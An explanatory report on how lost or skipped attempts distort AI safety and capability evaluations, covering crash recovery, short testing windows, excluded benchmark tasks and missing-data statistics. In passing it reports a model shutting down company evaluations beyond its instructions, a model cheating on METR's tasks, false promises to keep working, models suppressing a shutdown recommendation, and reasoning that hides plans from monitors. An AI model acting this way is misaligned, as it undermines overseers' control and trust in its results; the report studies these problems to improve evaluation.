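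These features save finished attempts, but to continue an unfinished one, the harness needs that attempt's run state. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes an optional feature that saves the agent's messages, the files in chosen folders and the harness's own records, by default every 500,000 tokens. In the invented evaluation, a crash near the end of an attempt would waste almost $21 worth of tokens without saved run state and about $2 with it.

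The agent software has to support the feature, and even then Inspect doesn't preserve running programs, open connections or the contents of memory. In a cybersecurity task, an agent that had broken into another machine might lose its connection and have to break in again.

Another restriction could affect cybersecurity evaluations in particular. Inspect does not resume an attempt if the saved folders contain certain kinds of file, including "setuid" programs, which run with their owner's privileges, because restoring such a file could be a security risk. Attackers sometimes use setuid programs to gain control of a computer, so the attempts that Inspect can't resume might include some in which the agent had made unusual progress.

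Retries can also bias a score. AISI gives the example of a bug that affects only certain kinds of input. If the harness repeats an attempt whenever the bug appears, those inputs get more chances to succeed. AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards whether retried attempts had significantly different results.

Even after a recovery, a log marked "success" may include attempts that never finished. An attempt that hangs can hang again every time Inspect retries it, so AISI provides an option to record such attempts as errors and close the log. Inspect then marks the log "success" if every expected attempt has a final record. The errors remain in the individual records, but a reader who checks only the status will miss them.

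If the transcripts are lost, evaluators have to repeat the work. Masters and colleagues argue that a set of attempts by AI agents is in practice lost if it isn't saved. Replacing it would require rebuilding the same combination of model, harness and tools, any of which may have changed, and paying for every attempt again.

### When the model changes or disappears

A model checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, saved at one point during that training. AISI also uses "checkpoint" for the saved state of a run. If a developer deletes a model checkpoint after an evaluation, the saved results remain valid, but nobody can repeat a lost attempt or add a new one. The loss is worse in a study of how a behaviour develops during training, because each checkpoint deleted before testing leaves a gap. Researchers could fill that gap only by training the model again,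 and the new copy might behave differently.

There is little public evidence that this has happened in safety research, or that lost run state has removed results. AISI's recovery tools show that its developers expect crashes, but not how often crashes destroy safety results. There is better evidence that model developers and providers replace one model version with another.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* shows how much results can differ between versions of a model. OpenAI tested o1-preview on capture-the-flag challenges to help judge its cybersecurity risk. With 12 attempts per challenge, a near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. If a team had lost some attempts on the near-final version and repeated them on the final one, its score would have combined results from two models with quite different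 abilities.

An evaluator who uses a public API may not know that the model has changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, could by default supply versions of a model with different degrees of compression under one name. A team that repeats lost attempts a week later might unknowingly test a different model.

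*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need lasting access to the same model version, even after the developer has replaced it. Without that access, independent researchers can't properly replicate a result.

### Why lost attempts are not always repeated

Evaluators could replace most of the attempts lost to these failures with enough money, time and continued access to the same model. In the invented evaluation, replacing the 50 lost attempts would cost $1,250, but the 400 launched attempts have already used the whole budget.

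Outside evaluators also work within an access window, the period in which they may test a model before its release. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect published figures from system cards and evaluators' reports, then spot-checked and corrected the results. The table shows a selection of these figures.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Published time for testing |
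|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
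| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |

Most of these windows are much shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. The list leaves out evaluations with no published duration, so it can't show what is typical. The figures also don't all measure the same thing. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR's work took 15 days, while METR reported three weeks, perhaps because three weeks contain 15 working days. For GPT-5, METR received access four weeks before release but spent three weeks on its evaluation.

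Technical failures are harder to recover from when the evaluation window is short. If a container problem takes two days to diagnose, an evaluator with three weeks can still repeat the damaged attempts, but one with three working days has almost no time left. Charnock and colleagues list the chance to rerun, adapt and debug evaluations among the main benefits of a longer window. They also acknowledge that it places demands on developers, who have to assign staff to the work and may have to delay a release.

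OpenAI reports that METR could not confidently set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities in the time it had. METR received an early version of the model on 26 August 2024 and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and finished testing on 9 September. At first the model struggled to use its tools and respond to feedback. The results improved substantially after METR did a small amount of work to adapt the agent software, but OpenAI reports that the rate of "potentially fixable failures" was still high. The speed of the API also made one comparison with other models imprecise.

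In most of these attempts, the agent ran and the grader recorded a failure, so the result was not strictly lost. But METR thought that only a small proportion of the failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. Simply removing them from the score would have risked overestimating the model's abilities, which METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns can happen when evaluators wrongly treat some failures as spurious. It would have been better to fix the agent and run it again, but METR would have needed more time.

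Rate limits can reduce the number of attempts a team completes in a short testing window. In July 2026, testers told Axios that they often had to share a single rate-limited API connection with other testers and quickly reached its cap. The 400 attempts in the invented evaluation would use 2.1 billion tokens, so finishing them in three days would require about 490,000 tokens per minute, day and night. If the team's share of the connection allowed 300,000 per minute, it would complete fewer than 250 attempts even without crashes, and that total would include any repeats.

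Evaluators have little power to demand better terms. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He attributed the short windows and limited API access to this arrangement.

Lack of time, like crashes and lost data, can prevent an evaluation from producing any formal result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The model's system card, as quoted by miclchen, says Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment at that stage because it expected the experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop. The card doesn't say how long Apollo had access, though Apollo has indicated that its testing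 window was shorter than the dates suggest.

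## How often are planned evaluations cut short?

Nobody has published a count of planned and completed safety evaluations across AI developers, so the share cut short is unknown. The evidence consists of individual disclosures in system cards, product announcements and evaluators' reports, often only a sentence or a footnote long.

The surveys closest to this question examine how well developers report their tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) assessed how thorough 20 evaluation reports were, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports of chemical and biological tests against the STREAM reporting standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers relied largely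 on public material, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Reviewers who rely on published material can't identify planned tests that it doesn't mention.

### Tasks missing from SWE-bench Verified

The clearest record of missing tasks comes from SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark. It contains 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, each checked by three software developers. A model passes a task if the software project's own tests succeed after the model's changes.

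Several published SWE-bench Verified scores cover fewer than the full 500 tasks. OpenAI used 477 for o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI attributes the reduction for o3 and o4-mini to infrastructure challenges. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the organisation's own version of the test, reports that Epoch AI uses 484 and that Anthropic fixed the problems and used all 500 for later releases.

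Epoch AI left out 16 tasks because they did not run reliably on its machines, which meant a correct answer might fail. Some had tests that needed internet access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating. Others used a project version that was incompatible with the supporting software specified for the task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes its 23 missing tasks as ones "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", which suggests that the company tried known correct solutions and dropped the tasks where those failed.

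Unlike a crash midway through an attempt, an exclusion of this kind can happen before the evaluator tests any model, and the same task is then missing for all of them. A team that excludes 23 tasks in advance can still finish its run without errors. A second attempt may succeed after a crash, but retrying an excluded task doesn't help unless someone repairs the task or the machine.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from April 2025, names the 23 tasks missing from the full set of 500 and gives two scores. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the other 477 tasks, or about 260. If the missing tasks all count as failures, the score falls to 52.1%.

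Four months later, the GPT-5 announcement listed the same 23 missing tasks but gave only the score that excludes them, 74.9%. Counting them as failures would lower it to 71.5%. GPT-5's lead over o3, which scored 69.1% with the same tasks missing, would shrink only from 5.8 points to 5.5. The omission matters more in comparisons between companies. A rival model that solved 73% of all 500 tasks would rank below GPT-5 on the published score, but above it if GPT-5's missing tasks counted as failures.

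The conservative score is a worst case, and the real effect of excluding tasks is probably much smaller. Epoch AI recalculated GPT-5 mini's score from a public leaderboard that covers all 500 tasks, leaving out the 16 tasks it excludes, and the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved 11 of those 16 tasks in at least one leaderboard run. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every other task and none of the 16.

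Anthropic later used all 500 tasks, which shows that engineers could fix the problem if they spent time on it. Whether OpenAI's GPT-5 evaluation was cut short depends on what counts as the plan. OpenAI had been leaving out the same tasks for months by then, so it probably planned to run 477. If so, the evaluation ran as planned, although it covered only 95.4% of the benchmark.

These scores measure general coding ability, but developers also use parts of the benchmark in safety assessments. The Future of Life Institute's inventory of developer-reported tests, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among one developer's tests of whether its model could do AI research.

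### Safety tests with a disclosed shortfall

Four documents from 2026 disclose similar cuts in tests of dangerous capabilities. Two are system cards: OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. The other two come from government evaluators, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

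The table combines these cases with those from SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators rarely publish their plans, so the third column usually gives the size of the whole benchmark.

| Model | Evaluation | Full or planned number | Number reported | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | 477 | Tasks could not run on OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | 489 | Tasks did not run reliably, according to Epoch AI |
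| Models tested by Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | 484 | Tasks did not run reliably |
| GPT-5.6 models | CVE-Bench | 40 tasks | 34 | Infrastructure challenges in adapting the benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | FrontierCyber | At least 205 tasks | 197 | Availability of devices |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | CoT-Control | Unclear | One type of instruction left out | "Technical reasons" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Cybench | 40 tasks | 35 | Infrastructural constraints |
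| Kimi K3 | Cybersecurity evaluations | Not stated | A selection | The way the model was hosted |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 tasks | A subset of unstated size | None given |

CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI uses the result to help judge whether a model has reached its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The six missing tasks, 15% of the benchmark, didn't keep any of the three GPT-5.6 models below that threshold, because OpenAI treated all three models as High. OpenAI relied on other evidence to rule out the next level, "Critical", including a test on widely used, well-defended software. The same gap could have mattered for a model just below High. OpenAI named the 23 coding tasks but not these six, so outsiders can't check whether the six were unusually hard.

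Irregular, an AI security company, runs FrontierCyber, an evaluation in which models look for unknown flaws in current software and hardware. It tested GPT-5.5 on 205 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 197, a difference of only 4%. But three of the eight missing tasks came from Elite, the hardest category, which shrank by a quarter, from 12 tasks to 9. Neither model solved an Elite task. A new and dangerous ability would stand out most in this category. The original plan for GPT-5.6 Sol may have included more than 205 tasks, since that is only the number Irregular ran for GPT-5.5.

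CoT-Control tests whether a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model that is good at this might be able to hide a harmful plan from people or software monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI says it left out the type of instruction that told the model to begin and end its reasoning with a phrase declaring the text "not suspicious". The size of the cut is unclear because the system card's text refers to nine types of instruction, the caption of the matching chart refers to eight, and it is unclear whether the nine include the excluded type.

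Anthropic may also have cut the number of attempts per task in its Cybench evaluation. Claude Mythos Preview made 10 attempts at each of the 35 capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 30 for the other three models in the chart, and the system card doesn't explain the difference. Coverage was 100% if Anthropic planned 35 tasks with 10 attempts each, but 29% if it planned all 40 tasks with 30 attempts each. Any cut probably did little harm, since the model succeeded in every attempt and Anthropic already considered the benchmark too easy to be informative.

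UK AISI and CAISI left whole evaluations out of their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and they don't list the ones they skipped. They published the assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the model. Because of the omissions, Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity score rests on a single benchmark of 41 exploit-development tasks. The score has a wider margin of error than those of other models, which draw on more tasks and more areas of cybersecurity.

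The main finding, that Kimi K3 was well behind the strongest models, probably holds despite this loss. Kimi K3 did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on its target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. A separate simulated attack on a company network gave a similar result. Neither test shows how Kimi K3 would have done in the areas the evaluators skipped.

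For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used statistics to fill in what it had not tested. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the results of many models. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on some of the 285 cybersecurity tasks and estimated a score of 32% for the full set. The method assumes that a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a higher chance on easier tasks. The estimate is reasonable if the same tasks are hard for this model as for others, but it would not reflect an unusual strength in a kind of task that CAISI didn't test. CAISI marks the score as an estimate but doesn't give the size of the subset, so readers can't judge how much of the score comes from real attempts.

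CAISI also left a benchmark of visual puzzles out of its cost comparison because of technical problems with a run of GPT-5.4 mini. It left out a second benchmark because its method couldn't yet handle the scoring format, so the comparison covers seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks.

### When the model is the cause

Some results are lost because of the model's behavior, even when the budget is sufficient and the machines work. METR (2026) began to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model cheated. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. It did not consider the measurement robust, and based its judgment of the model partly on other evidence. Counting missing attempts would not have revealed this problem, because the attempts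 existed.

A model can also stop an evaluation directly. During Anthropic's internal use of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model shut down all similar evaluations running at the company. The system card lists this as an example of reckless behaviour but doesn't report how many evaluations stopped or whether anyone restarted them.

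Propensity evaluations can run short of data if a model rarely shows the behaviour being studied. OpenAI tested how well a monitoring system could spot GPT-5.6 Sol making false promises to keep working in the background. The model made so few of these promises that each data point contained only two to five. Another part of the same group of tests produced no valid data points for similar reasons. A longer run might have helped, but OpenAI would have needed to know beforehand how rare the behaviour would be.

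### Why the known cases do not give a rate

Public information is not enough to calculate how often evaluations shrink, because neither the number of evaluations developers planned nor the number of those that fell short is available. The table contains only losses that evaluators chose to disclose.

Cuts are also easier to notice in public benchmarks than in private tests. Anyone can look up that CVE-Bench has 40 tasks, so readers would expect an explanation for a score based on 34, but they may not notice a cut to a private test with no published size. This may be why public benchmarks predominate in the table.

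A simple count would also make candid developers look worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card accounts for three rows of the table, while a developer that disclosed nothing would have none. Evaluators may also not be free to publish everything they want to. METR states in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. OpenAI therefore had a say over a public account of its own model's evaluation, though this doesn't show that it removed anything.

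Cost is not the stated reason for cutting any of the safety tests in the table. Large developers may rarely cut safety tests to save money, or they may not report it when they do. "Infrastructure challenges" may also reflect cost, if engineers could have fixed the problem with another week's work. Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, said they left Claude Opus 4.1 out of a capability benchmark because of its price.

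The frequency also depends on what is counted. OpenAI left the same 23 tasks out when evaluating at least four models, which could count as four shortened evaluations or as one decision that OpenAI kept in place. A system card may contain dozens of evaluations, so the share of cards with at least one shortened evaluation will be much higher than the share of evaluations that were shortened.

Error rates for individual attempts can't be used to estimate how often planned evaluations are cut short. METR treats strange API errors as routine when it tests unreleased models, but such errors don't necessarily shrink an evaluation. If an evaluation has 400 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of an infrastructure error, the chance of at least one error is 98%, but the team can still finish in full by repeating the four or so failed attempts. A team can also cut an evaluation before launch,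 as in the invented evaluation, without affecting the error rate.

### Discontinued clinical trials

In medicine, researchers can measure how often clinical trials are cut short because they can compare the trials with their original plans. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, obtained the plans of 347 trials from the ethics committees that had approved them in 2016 in the UK, Switzerland, Germany and Canada. About eight and a half years later, they checked what had happened to each trial. They counted a trial as discontinued if its investigators said so or if it had recruited less than 90% of the planned number of participants.

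By that definition, 108 of the 347 trials (31.1%) ended early. For another 13, the researchers couldn't establish the outcome. The rate was similar for trials approved in 2012, at 30%. Of the 2016 trials, 94.2% were in a public registry.

Researchers could often tell that a trial had stopped but not why. Speich and colleagues contacted committees and investigators to fill gaps in the record, but still had no clear reason for 17 of the 108 discontinued trials. Public registries alone leave larger gaps. *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* found no reason on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov for 53 of 112 discontinued trials. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* found none there for 33 of 57, and *Rates of discontinuation and non-publication* found none for 36 of 57 fracture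 trials. The last two studies counted trials of unknown status as discontinued, which probably inflates both the number of discontinued trials and the share without a reason.

Of the 276 trials in the main study that had publicly available results, 74 (26.8%) had ended early. Someone who looked only at those trials, without access to the trial plans, would have underestimated the true rate by about four points. The error could be larger or smaller for AI evaluations, where outsiders have little besides published results.

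The 31% figure does not apply to AI evaluations. Poor recruitment accounted for 49 of the 108 discontinued trials, a problem with no real equivalent in AI evaluations, because an evaluator with money and access can run the evaluation again. Lack of funding stopped only two trials. Others ended for good medical reasons, such as early evidence that a treatment worked or caused harm. Trials also run for years, while many AI evaluations take days.

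The definition would also produce odd results. If the plan was to run the full benchmarks, the 90% rule would count OpenAI's CVE-Bench run (85% of the benchmark) and Anthropic's Cybench run (87.5%) as discontinued, but not the SWE-bench Verified scores. Kimi K3's evaluation could not be classified because UK AISI and CAISI did not publish how many tests they originally planned to run.

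## Do missing attempts make a model look safer or more dangerous?

Missing attempts can raise or lower a model's score, depending on which attempts went missing and whether the evaluators dropped them or counted them as failures. A count of the missing attempts therefore doesn't show which way they moved the score.

### Three types of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the loss depends on. *The difference between missing completely at random and missing at random* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains the three types with medical records, but the definitions apply equally to attempts by an AI model.

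Attempts are missing completely at random if the lost ones are a random subset of all attempts. For example, a failing disk might destroy one result file in 20, regardless of what the files contain. This kind of loss makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it up or down. In the invented evaluation, if all the attempts were independent, a success rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points with the planned 1,000 attempts, 3.9 points with the 400 that the team launched and 4.2 points with the 350 usable ones. If the crashes and missing files were random, they added only 0.3 points to the margin of error.

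Attempts are missing at random if the recorded information fully explains how the lost ones differ from the kept ones. Bhaskaran and Smeeth acknowledge that the name is misleading. Suppose containers run out of memory most often on tasks that need large software packages, and that these tasks are also harder. The lost attempts would then have had a lower success rate than the rest. But the evaluators know which task each attempt belonged to. If crashes are unrelated to success among attempts at the same task, the evaluators can still make fair comparisons within each task.

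Attempts are missing not at random if the loss depends on what the result would have been, even after evaluators account for everything they recorded. In one attempt at a task, a model may find the answer and finish early, while in another it gets stuck and keeps reasoning until the harness stops it. A time limit then removes mostly failures. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index, which doctors are more likely to record for a patient who looks overweight. The recorded values are therefore too high on average, even among otherwise similar patients.

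Standard statistical methods work well when data are missing completely at random or missing at random. According to *Two-stage maximum likelihood approach for item-level missing data in regression*, data missing not at random are much harder to handle, because the analyst has to model how the loss happened in each case.

Lost attempts can be a non-random sample even when the cause has nothing to do with the model. If the harness runs tasks from easiest to hardest, a network outage in the last hour removes only hard ones. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) treats empty responses caused by latency, rate limits and safety refusals as missing completely at random. This is doubtful for all three. Long answers are more likely to time out, attempts with many requests are more likely to hit a rate limit, and models refuse most often when a request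 looks harmful. Many safety evaluations test how models respond to such requests.

Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress that nobody can tell from the data alone whether values are missing at random, because the answer depends on the missing values. AI evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they can often rerun lost attempts. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Puzzling-Bench*, a capability benchmark of puzzles that people had written for one another. Their harness stopped any request after 600 seconds, and they at first left the lost puzzles out of the score. Recovering 12 of Kimi K3's lost puzzles lowered its score from 65.0% to 62.9%, and recovering 26 of Grok 4.7's lowered its score from 55.0% to 50.6%. These figures imply that Kimi K3 solved only about 3 of its 12 recovered puzzles and Grok 4.7 about 4 of its 26.

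### Why long, hard and expensive attempts are the likeliest to go missing

Even random faults are more likely to end long attempts than short ones. If each request to a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that ends the attempt, faults would end 2% of the attempts that need 20 requests and 39% of those that need 500.

Hard tasks usually need more requests and tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve a task with the time the task would take a skilled person. On cybersecurity and software tasks, the two rise roughly in proportion. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, though individual tasks vary a lot. Faults therefore have the most opportunities to occur during the longest tasks. These tasks are also the most expensive to repeat, so a team short of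 money has a reason to leave them out.

Limits on time, memory and tokens add to the imbalance because they affect only attempts that run long or use a lot of memory or tokens. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a capability benchmark of professional computer work, limited each attempt to five hours. Agents reached that limit in 3.1% of attempts on the easiest of its three task tiers and 6.4% on the hardest.

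The difference between tiers would be easy to adjust for because each task's tier is known. But within each tier, the attempts that reached the limit also scored lower than the others, averaging 39.2 out of 100 versus 48.6 in the easiest tier and 1.3 versus 7.0 in the hardest. Some of this gap must come from the interruption, since the harness graded whatever files the agent had produced by then. The rest could reflect harder tasks within the tier, or attempts that were already going badly.

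### The missing answers of o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newly released o3 and o4-mini models on 740 visual puzzles from two versions of ARC-AGI. It ran both models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. The best models now far outperform both, but few evaluators have disclosed an incomplete test so fully.

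At high effort, most answers were missing. The table shows the results for 100 puzzles from the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize published the 53%, 82% and 89%, and the other figures in the middle columns are calculated from them. The last column comes from ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published a few months later.

| Model and effort | Puzzles answered | Accuracy on answered puzzles | Score with the rest marked wrong | Later score |
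|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium | 93 of 100 | 57% | 53% | – |
| o3, high | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini, high | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26% | 58.7% |

ARC Prize found evidence that the missing answers were not random. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones the models had failed at lower effort. It concluded that the partial results would probably exaggerate what the models could do. It kept them off its leaderboard but published them with a warning that they were at best an upper bound. For o3 at medium effort, it marked the seven missing puzzles as wrong, which can't have lowered the model's score by more than 7 points.

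The later scores show that the warning was justified. If the models had performed equally well in April, o3 would have solved about 48% of its 63 missing puzzles and o4-mini about 46% of its 71. The missing puzzles were much harder for the models than the ones they answered, so dropping them made o3 look 21 points better than its later score. Marking them all wrong would have made it look about 30 points worse than that score.

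The partial scores would have supported two other wrong conclusions. Going from medium to high effort appeared to raise o3's score by 29 points, but the gain in the later scores was about 8. o4-mini also appeared to outperform o3, but it scored lower than o3 in the later results.

On the second, harder version of the benchmark, o3 at high effort answered only 15 of 120 puzzles, with 6% accuracy, and o4-mini answered 11, with 18% accuracy. Their later scores were 6.5% and 6.1%. The 18% amounts to about two solved puzzles, so luck could easily explain why it was so much higher.

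Infrastructure caused at least part of the failure. ARC Prize's harness waited for each complete answer instead of streaming it, and it consistently timed out when models reasoned for a long time. According to the later article, OpenAI and some other providers had by then begun to offer ways to handle such long requests.

### Dropping lost attempts or counting them as failures

The size of the error depends on three quantities. Let c be the share of attempts that are usable, K the success rate among those attempts, and L the success rate that the lost attempts would have had. The true score is cK + (1 − c)L, which gives:

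error from dropping the lost attempts = (1 − c) × (K − L)

error from counting them as failures = −(1 − c) × L

Evaluators can drop missing attempts without distorting the model's success rate if those attempts would have succeeded as often as the others, or count them as failures if they would all have failed. Both conditions can hold only if no attempt could have succeeded.

Suppose an evaluation has 60 easy tasks, which the model solves 90% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it solves 30% of the time. The model attempts each task once, but crashes remove 5% of the easy attempts and 50% of the hard ones.

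| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Expected successes without crashes | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Lost attempts | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Usable attempts | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Expected successes among usable attempts | 51.3 | 6 | 57.3 |

The true score is 66%. An evaluator who drops the lost attempts will report about 74% (57.3/77), and one who counts them as failures will report about 57% (57.3/100). The same crashes can therefore make the model look more or less capable than it is.

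When a capability evaluation is used to check whether a model has reached a threshold, the low score is the more dangerous error. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 60%, counting the crashes as failures lets it release this model without them. The high score could lead to a delay or to safeguards that a weaker model doesn't need. Those are real drawbacks, but they don't expose anyone outside the company to a danger that the test should have detected.

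Dropping missing attempts isn't a safe default. In some safety tests a higher score means a safer model, as when the score is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. If dropping attempts inflates that score, the model looks safer than it is. Dropping can also distort comparisons over time. If last year's model got an inflated score because its crashed attempts were dropped, this year's model will seem to have improved less than it did.

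An inflated total can even hide a dangerous ability. In a cybersecurity task, a working exploit might crash the container, so the harness records an infrastructure error when the model succeeds. Suppose the 20 lost hard attempts in the example include 10 of the model's 12 successes on hard tasks. Dropping those 20 attempts still gives a total of about 69%, slightly above the true rate. But the model's success rate on hard tasks now appears to be 10% instead of 30%, and a new danger would show up on those tasks.

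Two capability studies handle lost attempts differently. *Group of Skills* (2026) drops attempts that failed because of the infrastructure but counts timeouts as failures. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) resumes an attempt up to five times if it runs out of time or steps, because discarding it would bias the score towards easier questions. Most attempts then don't have to be dropped or counted as failures, but slow attempts get more time than the original limit allowed.

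A timeout counts as a failure if the evaluator wants to know what an agent can do in an hour. But if the question is whether an attacker could use the model to break into a network at all, a run stopped after an hour doesn't answer it.

### Rare behaviour and small samples

Losing attempts is a problem for propensity evaluations even when the loss is random, because a smaller sample is more likely to miss a rare behaviour. If a model deceives users in 0.5% of attempts, the rate used earlier, the chance of seeing no deception in n attempts is 0.995ⁿ.

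| Attempts | Chance of missing the behaviour entirely | Highest plausible rate after zero cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 13% | 0.75% |
| 200 | 37% | 1.5% |

The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared in n attempts. This is the rate p at which the behaviour would still have a 5% chance of never appearing. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n when p is small.

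Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate the upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient had in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that finding no cases doesn't prove that a drug doesn't cause the side effect. If people use a model a million times a day, zero cases of deception in 200 attempts is compatible with as many as 15,000 cases a day. This limit assumes that the test resembles ordinary use and that the grader would have recognised any deception that occurred.

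The rule of three treats all attempts as interchangeable, but they often aren't. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are split equally among ten scenarios, and the model deceives users in only one scenario, in 5% of attempts. The overall rate is still 0.5%. If the team cuts every scenario from 100 attempts to 20, it has a 36% chance of missing the deception. If it instead keeps all 100 attempts in two randomly chosen scenarios, that chance is 80%, because it will probably drop the scenario with the deception. Both plans leave 200 attempts, so if no deception is observed, the rule of three gives the same upper bound of 1.5% for either plan.

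Losses are even worse when they depend on the behaviour being tested. If a model misbehaves in 0.5% of attempts, 1,000 attempts will produce about five cases. If crashes remove 50 attempts at random, the chance of losing all five cases is about 1 in 3.9 million. But a model that interferes with its monitoring or shuts down a process may end its own attempt, as Claude Mythos Preview ended evaluations at Anthropic. An evaluator who classifies such attempts as infrastructure errors and drops them could report 95% coverage and no misbehaviour.

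In *Propensity Inference*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would act against their users' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommended shutting the AI down. The first versions of their tests typically produced no cases, so they redesigned the scenarios to provoke the behaviour more often and collected over 600,000 attempts from 23 models in 11 scenarios. The resulting rates don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, and the study focuses on what makes it more or less frequent. A team that has lost most of its attempts could also redesign its scenarios to provoke more misbehaviour, but it would be answering a different question from the one it planned.

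### A smaller token budget is a hidden cut

Reducing the token budget, one of the three ways to save money in the invented evaluation, has the same effect as counting lost attempts as failures. When the model runs out of tokens, the harness stops it and the grader records a failure, but no attempt is missing.

AISI measured how much such limits can lead evaluators to underestimate models. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. For the most capable models it tested, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete a longer simulated attack, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

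The size of the effect varies greatly between benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared typical published token budgets with much larger ones on five capability benchmarks outside cybersecurity, averaging the gains over six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
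|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
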